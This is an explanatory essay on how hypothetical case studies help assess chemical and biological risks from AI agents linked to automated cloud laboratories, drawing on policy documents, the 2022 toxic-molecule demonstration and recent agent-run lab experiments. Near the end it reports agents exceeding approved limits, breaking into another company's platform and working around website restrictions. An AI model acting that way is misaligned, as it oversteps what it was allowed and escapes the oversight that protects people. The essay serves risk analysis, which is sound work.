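# Hypothetical case studies in assessing the risks of chemical and biological AI linked to automated laboratories

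## What is a hypothetical case study, and why use one for AI-run laboratories?

A hypothetical case study is a detailed account of an invented but possible course of events, written so that analysts can examine it as they would a real one. The method is useful for studying dangers before they occur, including those posed by laboratories in which AI models design molecules and plan experiments while machines do the physical work. These laboratories can speed up research on drugs, enzymes and materials, but they might also help someone make a dangerous substance or organism, deliberately or by accident. Specialists disagree about how worried to be.

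### How the models and the laboratory fit together

A chem-bio AI model helps analyse, predict or generate chemical or biological sequences, structures or functions. A protein design model, for instance, takes a description of a desired shape or function and returns amino acid sequences that might have it. Many chem-bio models do not read or write ordinary language, but a general-purpose AI agent does. Such an agent is a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots, that can also operate other software. A user can state a goal in plain English and leave the agent to choose a chem-bio model, run it and turn the output into laboratory instructions. Those instructions go to an automated laboratory, where software directs several connected instruments and people mainly support the machines.

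Suppose a company wants a detergent enzyme that survives hotter water. The agent calls a protein model, which proposes a few hundred variants (design). Robots assemble the DNA for each variant and put it into cells that make the protein (build). Other instruments heat the samples and measure which enzymes still work (test). The measurements go back to the model, which uses them to make better proposals for the next round (learn). Biologists call a cycle with this feedback a closed loop. An integrated system combines the AI models and the automated laboratory so that the cycle runs with little human work between steps.

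Linking AI to an automated laboratory matters because AI-generated designs often fail when made, and so need testing. A laboratory that can test hundreds of designs and feed the failures back to the model makes a mediocre model useful, whether the product is a detergent enzyme or a toxin. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Laboratories for Biotechnology* (2024) summarises an April 2024 workshop at which the Nobel laureate Frances Arnold suggested that AI should ultimately be able to create new proteins through such a cycle with no human involvement. She added that people and AI can each notice things the other misses.

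Much laboratory automation falls well short of this. A pipetting robot is a single instrument that moves liquid quickly and evenly, but a person carries the samples to the next machine and decides what to do with the result. A biofoundry is a whole facility for engineering organisms, where linked instruments and software cover most of the cycle, usually with resident staff who know the projects. A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that outside customers use remotely by submitting experiments through software. A facility can be both a biofoundry and a cloud laboratory, because the first term describes its purpose and the second describes how customers access it.

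D.J. Kleinbaum of the company Emerald Cloud Lab told the workshop that robots and human technicians in a cloud laboratory run experiments continuously and in parallel. Customers must plan every step beforehand because they cannot make changes partway through. His company vets the users and their experiments. He placed the cloud laboratories of 2024 about midway between a traditional laboratory and one that AI runs entirely, with software controlling the facility but people still designing the experiments.

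For risk assessment, these arrangements differ mainly in who could notice something odd. A scientist working beside a pipetting robot sees every sample, while the operator of a cloud laboratory sees a customer's account and a list of instructions, which an agent may have written. A cloud laboratory therefore needs screening to catch what a colleague would notice in person. Screening also has to cover the laboratory's latent capability, meaning whatever the machines could produce if someone misused or took control of them.

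### The 2024 request for information

On October 4, 2024, the US AI Safety Institute asked outside experts about these matters in a request for information, *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024). The institute is an office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Replies were due by December 3. The institute's examples of chem-bio AI models ranged from protein design tools to "autonomous experimental platforms", so it counted some laboratories, or at least the software running them, as models.

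Its definition covered only "novel" sequences, structures or functions. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) recommended striking the word because all such models learn from existing biology and nobody can easily establish when an output is truly new. The objection is also valid for laboratories, since a hazard is no safer because it is already known.

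In question 3a, the institute asked what research would clarify the risks when several AI models work together in an end-to-end workflow, or in automated laboratories that synthesise materials "independent of human intervention".

In its response, *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a non-profit partnership of public and private researchers, warned that two tools might each pass a safety evaluation alone and still pose a threat when a user chains them together. It reported that opinions varied on how much concern automated laboratories warrant. It asked for research on current and future capabilities and approximate timelines, together with risk assessment, and wanted case studies to inform that research "even if they are hypothetical". EBRC also listed among the most urgent research needs how closed-loop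 laboratories, coupled with chem-bio models, could make the development of hazardous products faster and more likely to succeed.

This exchange is slightly odd because the institute had encouraged respondents to send case studies, but EBRC sent none on automated laboratories and in effect suggested creating hypothetical ones. It did not explain what a hypothetical case should contain or how to judge one.

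Opinion was divided at the workshop eight months earlier. Joe Buccina of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, the congressional commission that sponsored the event, worried that AI could make it easier to develop a harmful agent and that more automation could increase cybersecurity vulnerability. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science wanted ways to identify automated experiments of concern and prevent the misuse of robotic equipment. Rob Carlson of the firm Planetary Technologies also saw risks in automation, but thought that many of the capabilities claimed for AI in biology were not achievable any time soon and that the hype was diluting the discussion. At least some of this disagreement is about timing, which may be why EBRC asked for timelines.

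NIST does not appear to have published a summary of the replies. In January 2025 it issued a second draft of its general guidance for developers, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), with an appendix on chemical and biological misuse. The appendix focuses on general-purpose models that help people with laboratory tasks, and leaves specialised ones, such as those for protein design, to other methods of measurement. EBRC's *Response to RFI on NIST AISI's Draft Document* (2025) supported the draft but asked NIST to characterise the risks of specialised design tools better.

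The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on June 3 that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick wanted the center to focus on "demonstrable risks", including biosecurity and chemical weapons. This kept chemical and biological risks on the agenda, but the word "demonstrable" is an awkward fit for hypothetical cases, because an invented event does not by itself demonstrate a risk. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records that a government taskforce that tests AI models for national security risks continued under the new name and had expanded by May 2026.

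By autumn 2026 the center had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of November 8 carried by ABC News, described a division with no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center had also stopped publishing its research, so the office that asked question 3a is no longer adding to the public literature on the subject.

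### Why direct evidence is thin

Past incidents provide limited evidence for settling the argument over AI-run laboratories. In its 2025 draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute named limited historical data on chemical and biological attacks as an obstacle to estimating even the baseline risk without AI. AI-run laboratories have existed for only the most recent part of that history. Companies also have little reason to announce that their staff stopped a suspicious order.

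Experiments could fill part of the gap, but treaties and national laws limit them. Researchers want to measure uplift, which is how much an AI system improves what a person can do. In an uplift study, one group attempts a task with the system and a comparable group attempts it without. But the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibit the development of biological and chemical weapons, so a researcher who tested whether AI helps people make one could break the law. To stay within the law, researchers often rely on stand-in tests, which are harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria.

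Experts must then judge whether success on the harmless task predicts success on the dangerous one. The institute's draft advised evaluators to document their assumptions about how well the tasks match and to consider several comparable tasks. One difficulty is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A robot may supply the manual skill that a beginner lacks, and a study of beginners at an ordinary bench would not measure this help.

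Specialised models are harder still to test. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found very few public methods for evaluating the risks of biological AI models. Question-and-answer tests for chatbots do not work on these models because they do not output natural language. The center proposed reusing performance tests that developers already run. For example, the developers of ESM3, a protein model, had compared a version trained without certain viral sequences against a version trained with them. Leaving the data out reduced performance on viral proteins without unduly harming it on others. This is useful evidence about a safeguard inside one model, but it does not show what that model could achieve with an agent operating it and a laboratory attached.

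Some of the missing evidence exists but is not public. Governments classify much of the relevant data, particularly on what states do with AI. In its draft, the institute asks developers and government agencies to cooperate because it sees developers as understanding the models and agencies as understanding the threats. Independent researchers often lack both kinds of knowledge.

Publication is a further obstacle, because even a lawful, unclassified result can be an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. EBRC warned that evaluation results could show people how to get past a model's safeguards. The institute's draft suggested publishing general frameworks, broad categories of attacker and the factors that analysts use to rank scenarios. It advised more caution with risk estimates for specific scenarios, newly identified routes to harm, and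 detailed scenarios. Advice like this leads to a public record with more methods than findings, and the most detailed hypothetical cases may never be published.

### What sets a hypothetical case apart

Suppose a chemistry group asks an AI agent to improve a weedkiller and lets it order experiments from a cloud laboratory over a long weekend. The group's instructions cover potency but not human safety. Laboratory staff approve the first batch on Friday. With each round, the agent moves toward compounds that are more poisonous to people, and nobody reviews the revised experiments. On Tuesday, a technician falls ill after handling a sample.

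The pathway of the case is the series of steps from the Friday approval to the illness, each of which is necessary. Its premises are the statements about technology, people and rules that must be true for the story to happen, for example that the laboratory lets an agent revise an experiment after approval. A threat scenario like those in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft is much less detailed. It names a type of harm in a line or two, and organisations can use it as a starting point for something more specific.

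If the weekend's events had really happened, investigators could read the logs, interview the technician and perhaps find a cause that no writer would have thought of, such as a mislabelled freezer or a manager on leave. A hypothetical case contains only what its author put in and what follows from it.

An analogue case is a real event in another field or period that analysts use as evidence about a kind of event that has not yet happened. Carlson offered one at the National Academies workshop. He said that after earlier action on guidelines for screening DNA orders, a new tier of suppliers appeared, mostly outside the United States, that catered specifically to customers who wanted to avoid screening. Customer checks for cloud laboratories might have the same result. The resemblance is doubtful, though, because a cloud laboratory costs far more to set up than a mail-order business, which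 could slow the rise of competitors with lax checks.

A forecast attaches a probability, and usually a date, to a stated outcome. A forecaster might give a 15 percent chance that some cloud laboratory will report an injury from an agent-revised experiment before 2030, without having to explain how it would happen. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute and Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania told the workshop about their studies of forecasts about AI. In those studies, experts were more concerned than talented generalist forecasters about AI causing a catastrophe this century, and after months of organised discussion few people showed any willingness to change their views. A case study gives people who disagree a list of premises they can check one at a time, though it yields no probability of its own.

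Capability tests measure what a system does now, under set conditions. To check the weedkiller story, evaluators could give the agent a harmless task, such as improving a food dye, and count how often it revises an experiment without asking for new approval. EBRC also suggested testing complex scenarios in a digital twin, a virtual copy of a laboratory process, to reduce the physical risk. Either test could support or undermine a premise about the agent, but not show whether the laboratory's staff would have looked at the revisions over a long weekend.

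A tabletop exercise is a structured discussion in which participants decide how to respond to an invented event as it unfolds. A facilitator might bring together the cloud laboratory's manager, the chemistry group's safety officer and a public health official, tell them that a technician is ill, and ask each whom they would call. An hour later, the facilitator adds that two other customers used the same agent that weekend. A written case can supply the opening of such an exercise, but the participants' decisions then change what happens next, and the organisers want to observe those decisions.

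## What can an invented case show, and how can it mislead?

An invented case can prove some things about a risk, though seldom the things people most want to know. Suppose a cloud laboratory claims that its review process catches every dangerous experiment. In the weedkiller story, an AI agent revised experiments all weekend after staff had approved only the first batch. If that could happen under the laboratory's actual rules, with existing machines and software, the claim is false. It does not need to have happened, because the claim covers any experiment a customer might submit.

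The refutation holds only if the case's premises are true. If the laboratory's software locks an experiment once staff approve it, the agent could not have revised it, so the refutation fails. Checking the premises requires reading the rules and trying the software.

Working through a possible case can also reveal an unexamined assumption before any incident does. Governments watch for chemical weapons work partly by tracking who buys certain chemicals and equipment, which makes sense as long as people who make a chemical have to buy the ingredients. In OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an expert group advising the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons points out that a person who combines AI tools for planning a synthesis with a remote laboratory might never handle the ingredients or the equipment. Purchase records would then show only part of what that person was doing.

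A case also produces questions that someone could answer, such as whether anyone at the laboratory reads an agent's revisions on a Sunday.

But a possible event has a probability above zero, and so does almost everything else. The weedkiller story is equally possible whether such weekends happen monthly or never. It is no better as a measure of uplift:

uplift = P(success with the AI system) − P(success without it)

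A story about someone who succeeds with AI describes, at best, one route to the first kind of success, and it gives no information about the second term.

Even real exercises can lack a comparison group. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 exercise in which three small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to learn how someone might plan a biological attack. Soice and colleagues, who ran it, concluded that such models would make dangerous agents widely accessible. But no group had worked without a chatbot. When researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, later gave some of their 45 participants the internet alone and others the internet plus a language model, the second group's plans did not score significantly higher. Those models are long out of date, so the result is a poor guide to current systems, but a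 comparison is still needed. An invented case has no comparison group either, and the actions it describes never took place.

### Generalising from one case

Researchers who study real cases have long argued about how much they can conclude from just one. In *Case Study Research*, first published in 1984, the social scientist Robert Yin distinguished two ways of generalising. Statistical generalisation uses a sample to draw conclusions about a population, as when a pollster questions a thousand voters to estimate what the rest think. In analytic generalisation, a researcher generalises from a case to a theory. If she studies how one hospital lost control of an outbreak, she cannot say how many others would do the same, but she can ask whether events fitted a theory, such as that night staff hesitate to depart from a written protocol. She can then look for the same mechanism elsewhere.

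An invented case loses much of this value as evidence. What the researcher found at the hospital could have contradicted the theory, and the theory gains support because it didn't. If the weedkiller agent drifts toward poisonous compounds, that is because someone wrote the story that way, and even a thousand such stories would be no evidence about how real agents behave.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a scholar of planning, defended single cases in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006). He advised researchers to look for critical cases, chosen so that a finding there probably holds elsewhere. In one of his examples, an occupational health clinic wanted to know whether organic solvents damaged workers' brains. It picked one workplace that followed all the safety regulations, rather than a representative sample. If workers there had brain damage, workers at careless firms probably had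 it too.

An author can choose an invented workplace in the same way, even though it has no real patients to study. If the weedkiller story is set in a well-run laboratory with an honest customer and competent staff, and the rules still permit the harm, nobody can blame the problem on bad laboratories. A story that needs a corrupt manager, a broken alarm and a careless customer is a much weaker objection to the rules.

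Philosophers have asked a similar question about thought experiments, which also involve no observation. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If heavier bodies fall faster, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the pair should also fall faster than the heavy stone alone because it weighs more. Galileo could therefore show that the theory contradicts itself without dropping a stone. The philosopher of science John Norton argues that thought experiments are simply arguments, with picturesque details that the conclusion does not need.

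Norton's view suggests testing an invented case by removing a detail and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. The laboratory's review would still have a gap if the technician never fell ill. But there would be no gap if staff read every revision on Saturday morning, so the conclusion depends on the assumption that they don't, and that assumption needs evidence.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that thought experiments can also show scientists that a familiar concept no longer fits the world. One such concept in laboratory rules is "an experiment". Staff approve one, but after an AI agent has revised it forty times, it is unclear whether it is still the experiment they approved. This question rarely arose when a person made every change by hand.

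An invented case becomes better evidence when its author gives up control of part of it. For example, a team can check the case's central question against a real rulebook or test it on working software, and may get an answer they didn't expect.

### A "what if" about drug-discovery software

The best-known example began when Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small firm in North Carolina, to speak about how people could misuse drug-discovery AI. The talk was for a conference the laboratory runs every two years on scientific developments that might affect the weapons treaties. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the firm's chief executive, Sean Ekins, began to brainstorm with a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina.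 Their software normally avoided toxic molecules, and they considered what would happen if it looked for them instead.

*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reports that when the team tried it, the software took less than six hours to generate 40,000 molecules that scored within the range they had set. These included known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that a model predicted to be more toxic than the known agents. Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors published the result in March 2022 but withheld the details of the method.

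The demonstration showed that software built to find medicines is not harmless just because of its purpose. The known nerve agents provide a partial check on the results. The team had not included them in the training data, so their appearance in the output suggests that the software had picked up something real about toxicity. No such check exists for the new molecules. The figure of 40,000 is a count of predictions, an unknown number of which are wrong.

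The work was entirely computational. It left open whether anyone could make the new molecules, whether they would behave as predicted, and whether they would be of any use to someone who wanted to cause harm. Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology made a similar point about biological designs at an April 2025 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). She said that such designs are hypotheses on a computer and become a worry as biological agents only when someone transfers them to the physical world.

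Critics paid more attention to these gaps than headline writers did. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) argued that nearly everyone in computational drug design already knew that software for reducing toxicity could increase it. He thought it very unlikely that a chemical agent designed by AI would ever pose more than a theoretical threat, because no model could reliably judge whether a molecule was practical to make, and because people who want chemical weapons already have effective ones. In his view, the paper he criticized proposed restrictions to address a problem it had not shown to exist.

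His point about uplift is good, since rediscovering a known weapon gives nobody a new capability. His point about obviousness is weaker, because an idea can be obvious once somebody states it and still be missed by people who should have thought of it. Ekins and his colleagues had spent decades in the field and had worked on neurotoxins, yet they wrote that the thought had never struck them.

In *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, an essay for Asimov Press, the medical researcher Chris Bassil argued that AI alone would probably not produce apocalyptic poisons soon, just as it had not produced miracle drugs. A promising drug molecule still has to be stable, manufacturable and acceptable to regulators. The comparison is imperfect, since someone making a poison does not need a regulator's approval.

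Other readers took the demonstration as proof of the whole danger. A commentary on Lawfare, a website about national security law, said that one might wish this were science fiction, but it was not. That is correct about the computing, but the danger also depends on somebody making and using a molecule, and the published result offers no evidence about those steps.

Later assessments have been more careful about how far the result extends. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that designing a biological agent that spreads between people is more complicated than designing a toxic molecule. Applying the 2022 result to pandemics therefore requires a separate argument. The expert committee behind the report also regarded physical production as a bottleneck that better design models do not remove, though it said that automated laboratories might one day ease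 the burden of testing.

In 2026, the OPCW group cited the demonstration to illustrate how such models can, in some configurations, reduce the expertise people need to explore hazardous chemicals. This may be true, but the demonstration did not test it, because specialists ran their own company's software and no novice took part. As of December 2024, Peppin and colleagues also knew of no public experiments on people using AI to misdirect autonomous laboratories.

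The demonstration also created risks. Ekins told the 2025 workshop that he had no training in such matters and had not assessed the benefits and risks. He owned the company, so nobody supervised him. Spiez approved the manuscript before submission, and the journal's editor and reviewers cut further details. After publication, before anyone knew whether the molecules would work, people contacted Ekins hoping to use the technology for malicious purposes, including chemical weapons, and he refused. He said he would probably not have published if he had foreseen the consequences.

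### Why a detailed story seems more likely

A case needs detail so that analysts can examine it, but the detail also changes how likely readers think it is. By the rules of probability, adding a detail can never make an event more probable. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because A happens every time that both happen. A poisoning at a cloud laboratory is at least as probable as a poisoning at a cloud laboratory after an agent revised the experiments over a long weekend. The second may well sound likelier, because it comes with a reason.

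Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, named this mistake the conjunction fallacy and found it among people who used scenarios professionally. In July 1982, they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, at 0.47 percent compared with 0.14 percent (geometric means).

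The effect was smaller for other events. The forecasters' average probability estimate was 0.22 percent for a 30 percent drop in American oil consumption, and 0.36 percent for the same drop together with a dramatic rise in prices. Among 245 students, the average was 2.2 percent for a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and 3.1 percent for a California earthquake that caused such a flood.

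People sometimes judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, and a causal link between the two appears to explain much of this error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random for a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second cannot be more likely, but 58 percent chose it. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, only 29 percent made the error. In another problem, students thought it more likely that a suspect had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police than that he had killed an employee. People who write cases cannot easily avoid this problem, because a pathway consists of causal links and an attacker without a motive is hard to analyse.

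Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios favour outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, and are a poor way to judge outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing. A case about an AI-run laboratory could therefore overstate or understate the risk. An attacker's plan and the laboratory's safety plan may both look too reliable, because stories tend to leave out the many mundane ways a plan can fail. One response is to multiply the probabilities along a pathway, but this has its own difficulties.

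They thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on its probability, but they objected to using them as the main way to estimate that probability.

Psychologists have disputed how robust the error is. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* reviews Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many such biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies ("how many out of 100?") instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found that asking about frequencies greatly reduced the error. Ralph Hertwig thought it eliminated the error, and Kahneman disagreed. In 2001 the two ran joint experiments, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and still found the error with some frequency wordings. A year later, Ashley Sides and colleagues reported that people made the error as often when they placed bets as when they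 judged probabilities. The error is therefore real, but its size depends a good deal on how the question is worded.

The Istanbul result can be read another way. No forecaster saw both versions, so none of them broke the rule. Forecasters who read only about a suspension of relations may not have thought of Poland, in which case the longer question reminded the other group of a route to suspension that the first group had missed. The two averages cannot both be right, but the experiment does not show whether the longer story made one too high or a lack of imagination made the other too low.

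### What imagining an outcome does

Even without a detailed story, picturing an event can make it seem more likely. John Carroll tested this in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978). Before the 1976 American presidential election, some participants imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did, though neither group had learned anything new about the election. A second experiment, about a college football team's coming season, gave similar results. Carroll proposed that people judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind, and that imagining it makes it come to mind more easily.

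Later work found that imagining an event doesn't always make it seem more likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented illness, giving some of them symptoms that are easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others vaguer ones, such as an inflamed liver. Trying to imagine the easy symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the disease, but trying to imagine the hard ones made them think it less likely. A case about a stolen vial may therefore alarm readers more than it should, while one about a slow error in the software that schedules experiments may leave them too calm because they struggle to picture it.

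Imagining an outcome can also improve an analysis. In *Back to the Future* (1989), Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington studied what they called prospective hindsight, in which people explain a future event as though it had already happened. They reported that people gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when they treated an outcome as certain. Whether the event was set in the past or the future made little difference if it was equally certain. People asked to explain why a technician is ill should therefore list more reasons than people asked whether a technician could fall ill.

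Management writers have claimed more for this than the experiments support. The psychologist Gary Klein wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007 that prospective hindsight improves people's ability to identify reasons correctly by 30 percent. But Mitchell and her colleagues counted and classified the reasons people gave and did not test whether they were correct. A longer list of reasons is still useful to someone looking for weak points. However, the exercise asks people to treat an outcome as certain, and Carroll's results suggest that this may make them think it more likely than before.

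### Which stories people tell

Authors choose events that seem worth an analyst's time, so nobody writes a case study in which an agent improves a weedkiller and no harm follows. Journalists then choose the most alarming of the published cases. In slides from 2025, Ekins listed the attention that followed his paper, including a call from the FBI, talks with White House staff and coverage in the *Financial Times* and the *Washington Post*. All of it followed from roughly one afternoon's computing. A reader who judged the danger by the number of articles would be counting the same event many times.

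Expert review does not reliably correct for how dramatic a case is. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience described to the National Academies workshop how reviewers responded when his company and Microsoft reported that AI tools could help protein designs evade some DNA screening. The reviewers disagreed widely about the risk of publishing, roughly in line with their tolerance for risk. The most cautious could have an outsized influence, because information was removed from a paper until every reviewer was satisfied. No one could settle the disagreement by making the proteins and testing them as weapons.

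Nick Sofroniew of the company EvolutionaryScale had a smoother experience. His company asked outside experts to focus on concrete, immediate risks rather than imagined ones, and the experts agreed with one another fairly easily. He thought the instruction might explain why. It may also have excluded the questions they would have disagreed about.

A case about harm tends to omit benefits, because a pathway contains only the steps that lead to the harm. An official who read the weedkiller story and barred AI agents from cloud laboratories would also stop a company that wanted a better detergent enzyme, a use the story leaves out. In an essay for Asimov Press, Bassil recalls that mustard gas suppressed the bone marrow of exposed soldiers, which led researchers to treatments for leukaemia and lymphoma. Von Csefalvay feared that alarm over the 2022 paper would bring regulation that hindered research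 without making anyone safer.

Restrictions do impede useful research. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told the National Academies workshop that scientists know less than they should about H5N1 influenza, which was then circulating in birds and cows, partly because it has been so difficult to study. An invented case can show that a rule has a gap, but deciding whether to close it requires information from outside the story about what else the new rule would prevent.

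### Failure of imagination

Invented cases can mislead, but they are still worth considering while better data are lacking. Peppin and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the available evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biology, but they also wrote that dismissing the possibility would be irresponsible. No public experiments had tested AI with autonomous laboratories, so the lack of evidence of risk from that combination is not reassuring.

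People are also poor at noticing what a list leaves out. In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed participants a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. Some participants saw a version without several of the main causes. They should have attributed about six times as many failures to "all other problems" as those who saw the full diagram, but they attributed only about twice as many. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake. An official reading a neat list of laboratory risks could likewise fail to notice that an important one is missing.

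The best-known official account of this error is *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), which identified failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. In 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration had considered a suicide hijacking and judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. The analysts assumed that hijackers want to bargain. A written case in which the hijackers did not want to bargain would have made this assumption obvious, though it could not have shown that the assumption was false.

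The commission also found that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not analysed how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon. If analysts had done so, they might have seen that the attackers' main difficulty would be finding someone willing to die and able to fly a large jet. They could then have looked for warning signs, such as unusual students at flight schools. The commission recommended "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination".

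The commission knew in hindsight which threat was real. Before the attacks, officials could have imagined hundreds of others, and no report measures the effort they would have wasted on those. Several people had also imagined this kind of attack. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, had worried about aircraft as weapons, and told the commission he owed the idea more to Tom Clancy's novels than to intelligence warnings. But nobody had worked out what the attackers would need and then looked for it.

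## What facts about AI-run laboratories must a case respect?

An analyst can't work out what an attacker or a careless customer would need without knowing what the machines can already do. The weedkiller story assumes that an AI agent can run experiments for a weekend without supervision, that the laboratory lets it revise them after approval, and that a technician still handles the samples. These assumptions are more plausible in late 2026 than they were when EBRC asked for case studies two years earlier, but the evidence for them is uneven. A capability counts as measured if researchers have tested it against a comparison group or a known right answer. It counts as operator-reported if the account comes from the people who built or ran the system, who know it best but have reasons to show it working. Much of what cases assume is untested.

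### What GPT-5 did in Ginkgo's laboratory

The largest demonstration in biology so far appears to be one that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how the companies connected the language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston to reduce the cost of making proteins in a mixture of extracted cell machinery instead of in living cells. Over six months, the system tested about 36,000 mixtures. The best one made a standard fluorescent protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the previous record of $698. All of this information comes from the companies that ran the project.

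The companies' technical paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how GPT-5 and Ginkgo's staff divided the work. GPT-5 chose the ingredients and amounts, analysed the measurements, kept a laboratory notebook and designed the next batch. It also suggested more than 20 new ingredients, several of which ended up in the best mixtures. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' protocols, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines. In early notes, GPT-5 pointed out that supposedly identical samples were giving very different results, and staff fixed this by reformulating several solutions and testing them by hand.

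Performance jumped in the fourth of the six rounds, when GPT-5 gained internet access, data analysis tools and a paper describing the previous record. Ginkgo had also just improved the DNA and the cell extract, so the result does not show how much of the 40 percent GPT-5 could have achieved without the staff's improvements. The record cost comes from follow-up tests that people did by hand in small tubes. In the robots' plates, the same mixture made about a tenth as much protein per litre.

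A case could safely put the scale at "tens of thousands" of mixtures. The paper gives an overall total of 36,000, but 29,527 on 480 plates for the six rounds.

Before the robots ran each design, software checked whether it was complete and whether the laboratory could carry it out. Only two of the 480 plates turned out to have fundamental flaws. In one, GPT-5 had changed a volume that was supposed to be fixed, so the wells received too much liquid, and the team tightened the check afterwards. In the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only two sugars. Treating a check like this as a safety review would be a mistake in a case, since a dangerous experiment can also be well specified.

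OpenAI notes that the work covered one protein and one production system, and that people had to oversee protocol improvements and handle the ingredients. The run supports the premise that an agent can direct thousands of similar experiments for months within a procedure that experts have built. It gives much less support to a scenario in which a stranger opens an account, describes a new kind of experiment and leaves the rest to the agent.

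### Agents that work overnight and build new skills

Laboratories have been able to adjust their own experiments since at least 1988. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, describe a system from that year in which a robotic arm and an optical instrument tuned chemical reactions to increase their yield. They rank such laboratories on a five-level scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars. A level 3 laboratory runs the whole experimental cycle and needs people only when something unusual happens. A level 5 laboratory would do a researcher's work independently, and people would only set its goals and keep it supplied. In July 2025, most were at level 3, a few had reached level 4 and none was at level 5.

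Two demonstrations from the University of Toronto in November 2026, both reported by the people who ran them, went further in autonomy, though not in scale. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), an agent had access to an instrument that identifies the chemicals in a sample. The experiment tried 24 sets of conditions for making a dye, plus four controls. A researcher approved limits once, including which samples the agent could measure and how many measurements it could make. After that, the agent chose what to measure next without asking. At one point it worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results. Chemists confirmed its readings and its judgement about which samples had failed.

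The weekend in the weedkiller story is therefore now plausible, at least for measuring samples. But the story also depends on the agent going beyond what staff approved, and in Toronto the software strictly enforced those limits. It issued 12 refusals in the first 52 minutes, including one when the agent tried to start a measurement before the researcher had given it permission to run any.

The humans caused the lapse. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every sample, which required raising the limit from 20 measurements to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the team wrote the new limit directly into the record, bypassing the approval process. The change was harmless, and Liu and colleagues report it as a weakness of their design. A similar workaround would be a believable way for a laboratory in a case study to lose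 track of what it has approved.

In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR described how agents in an OpenAI test broke into another company's platform. In October, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. These incidents are analogues for a laboratory agent that exceeds its task, but they involved only software, and no one has tested whether an agent would do the same with laboratory equipment.

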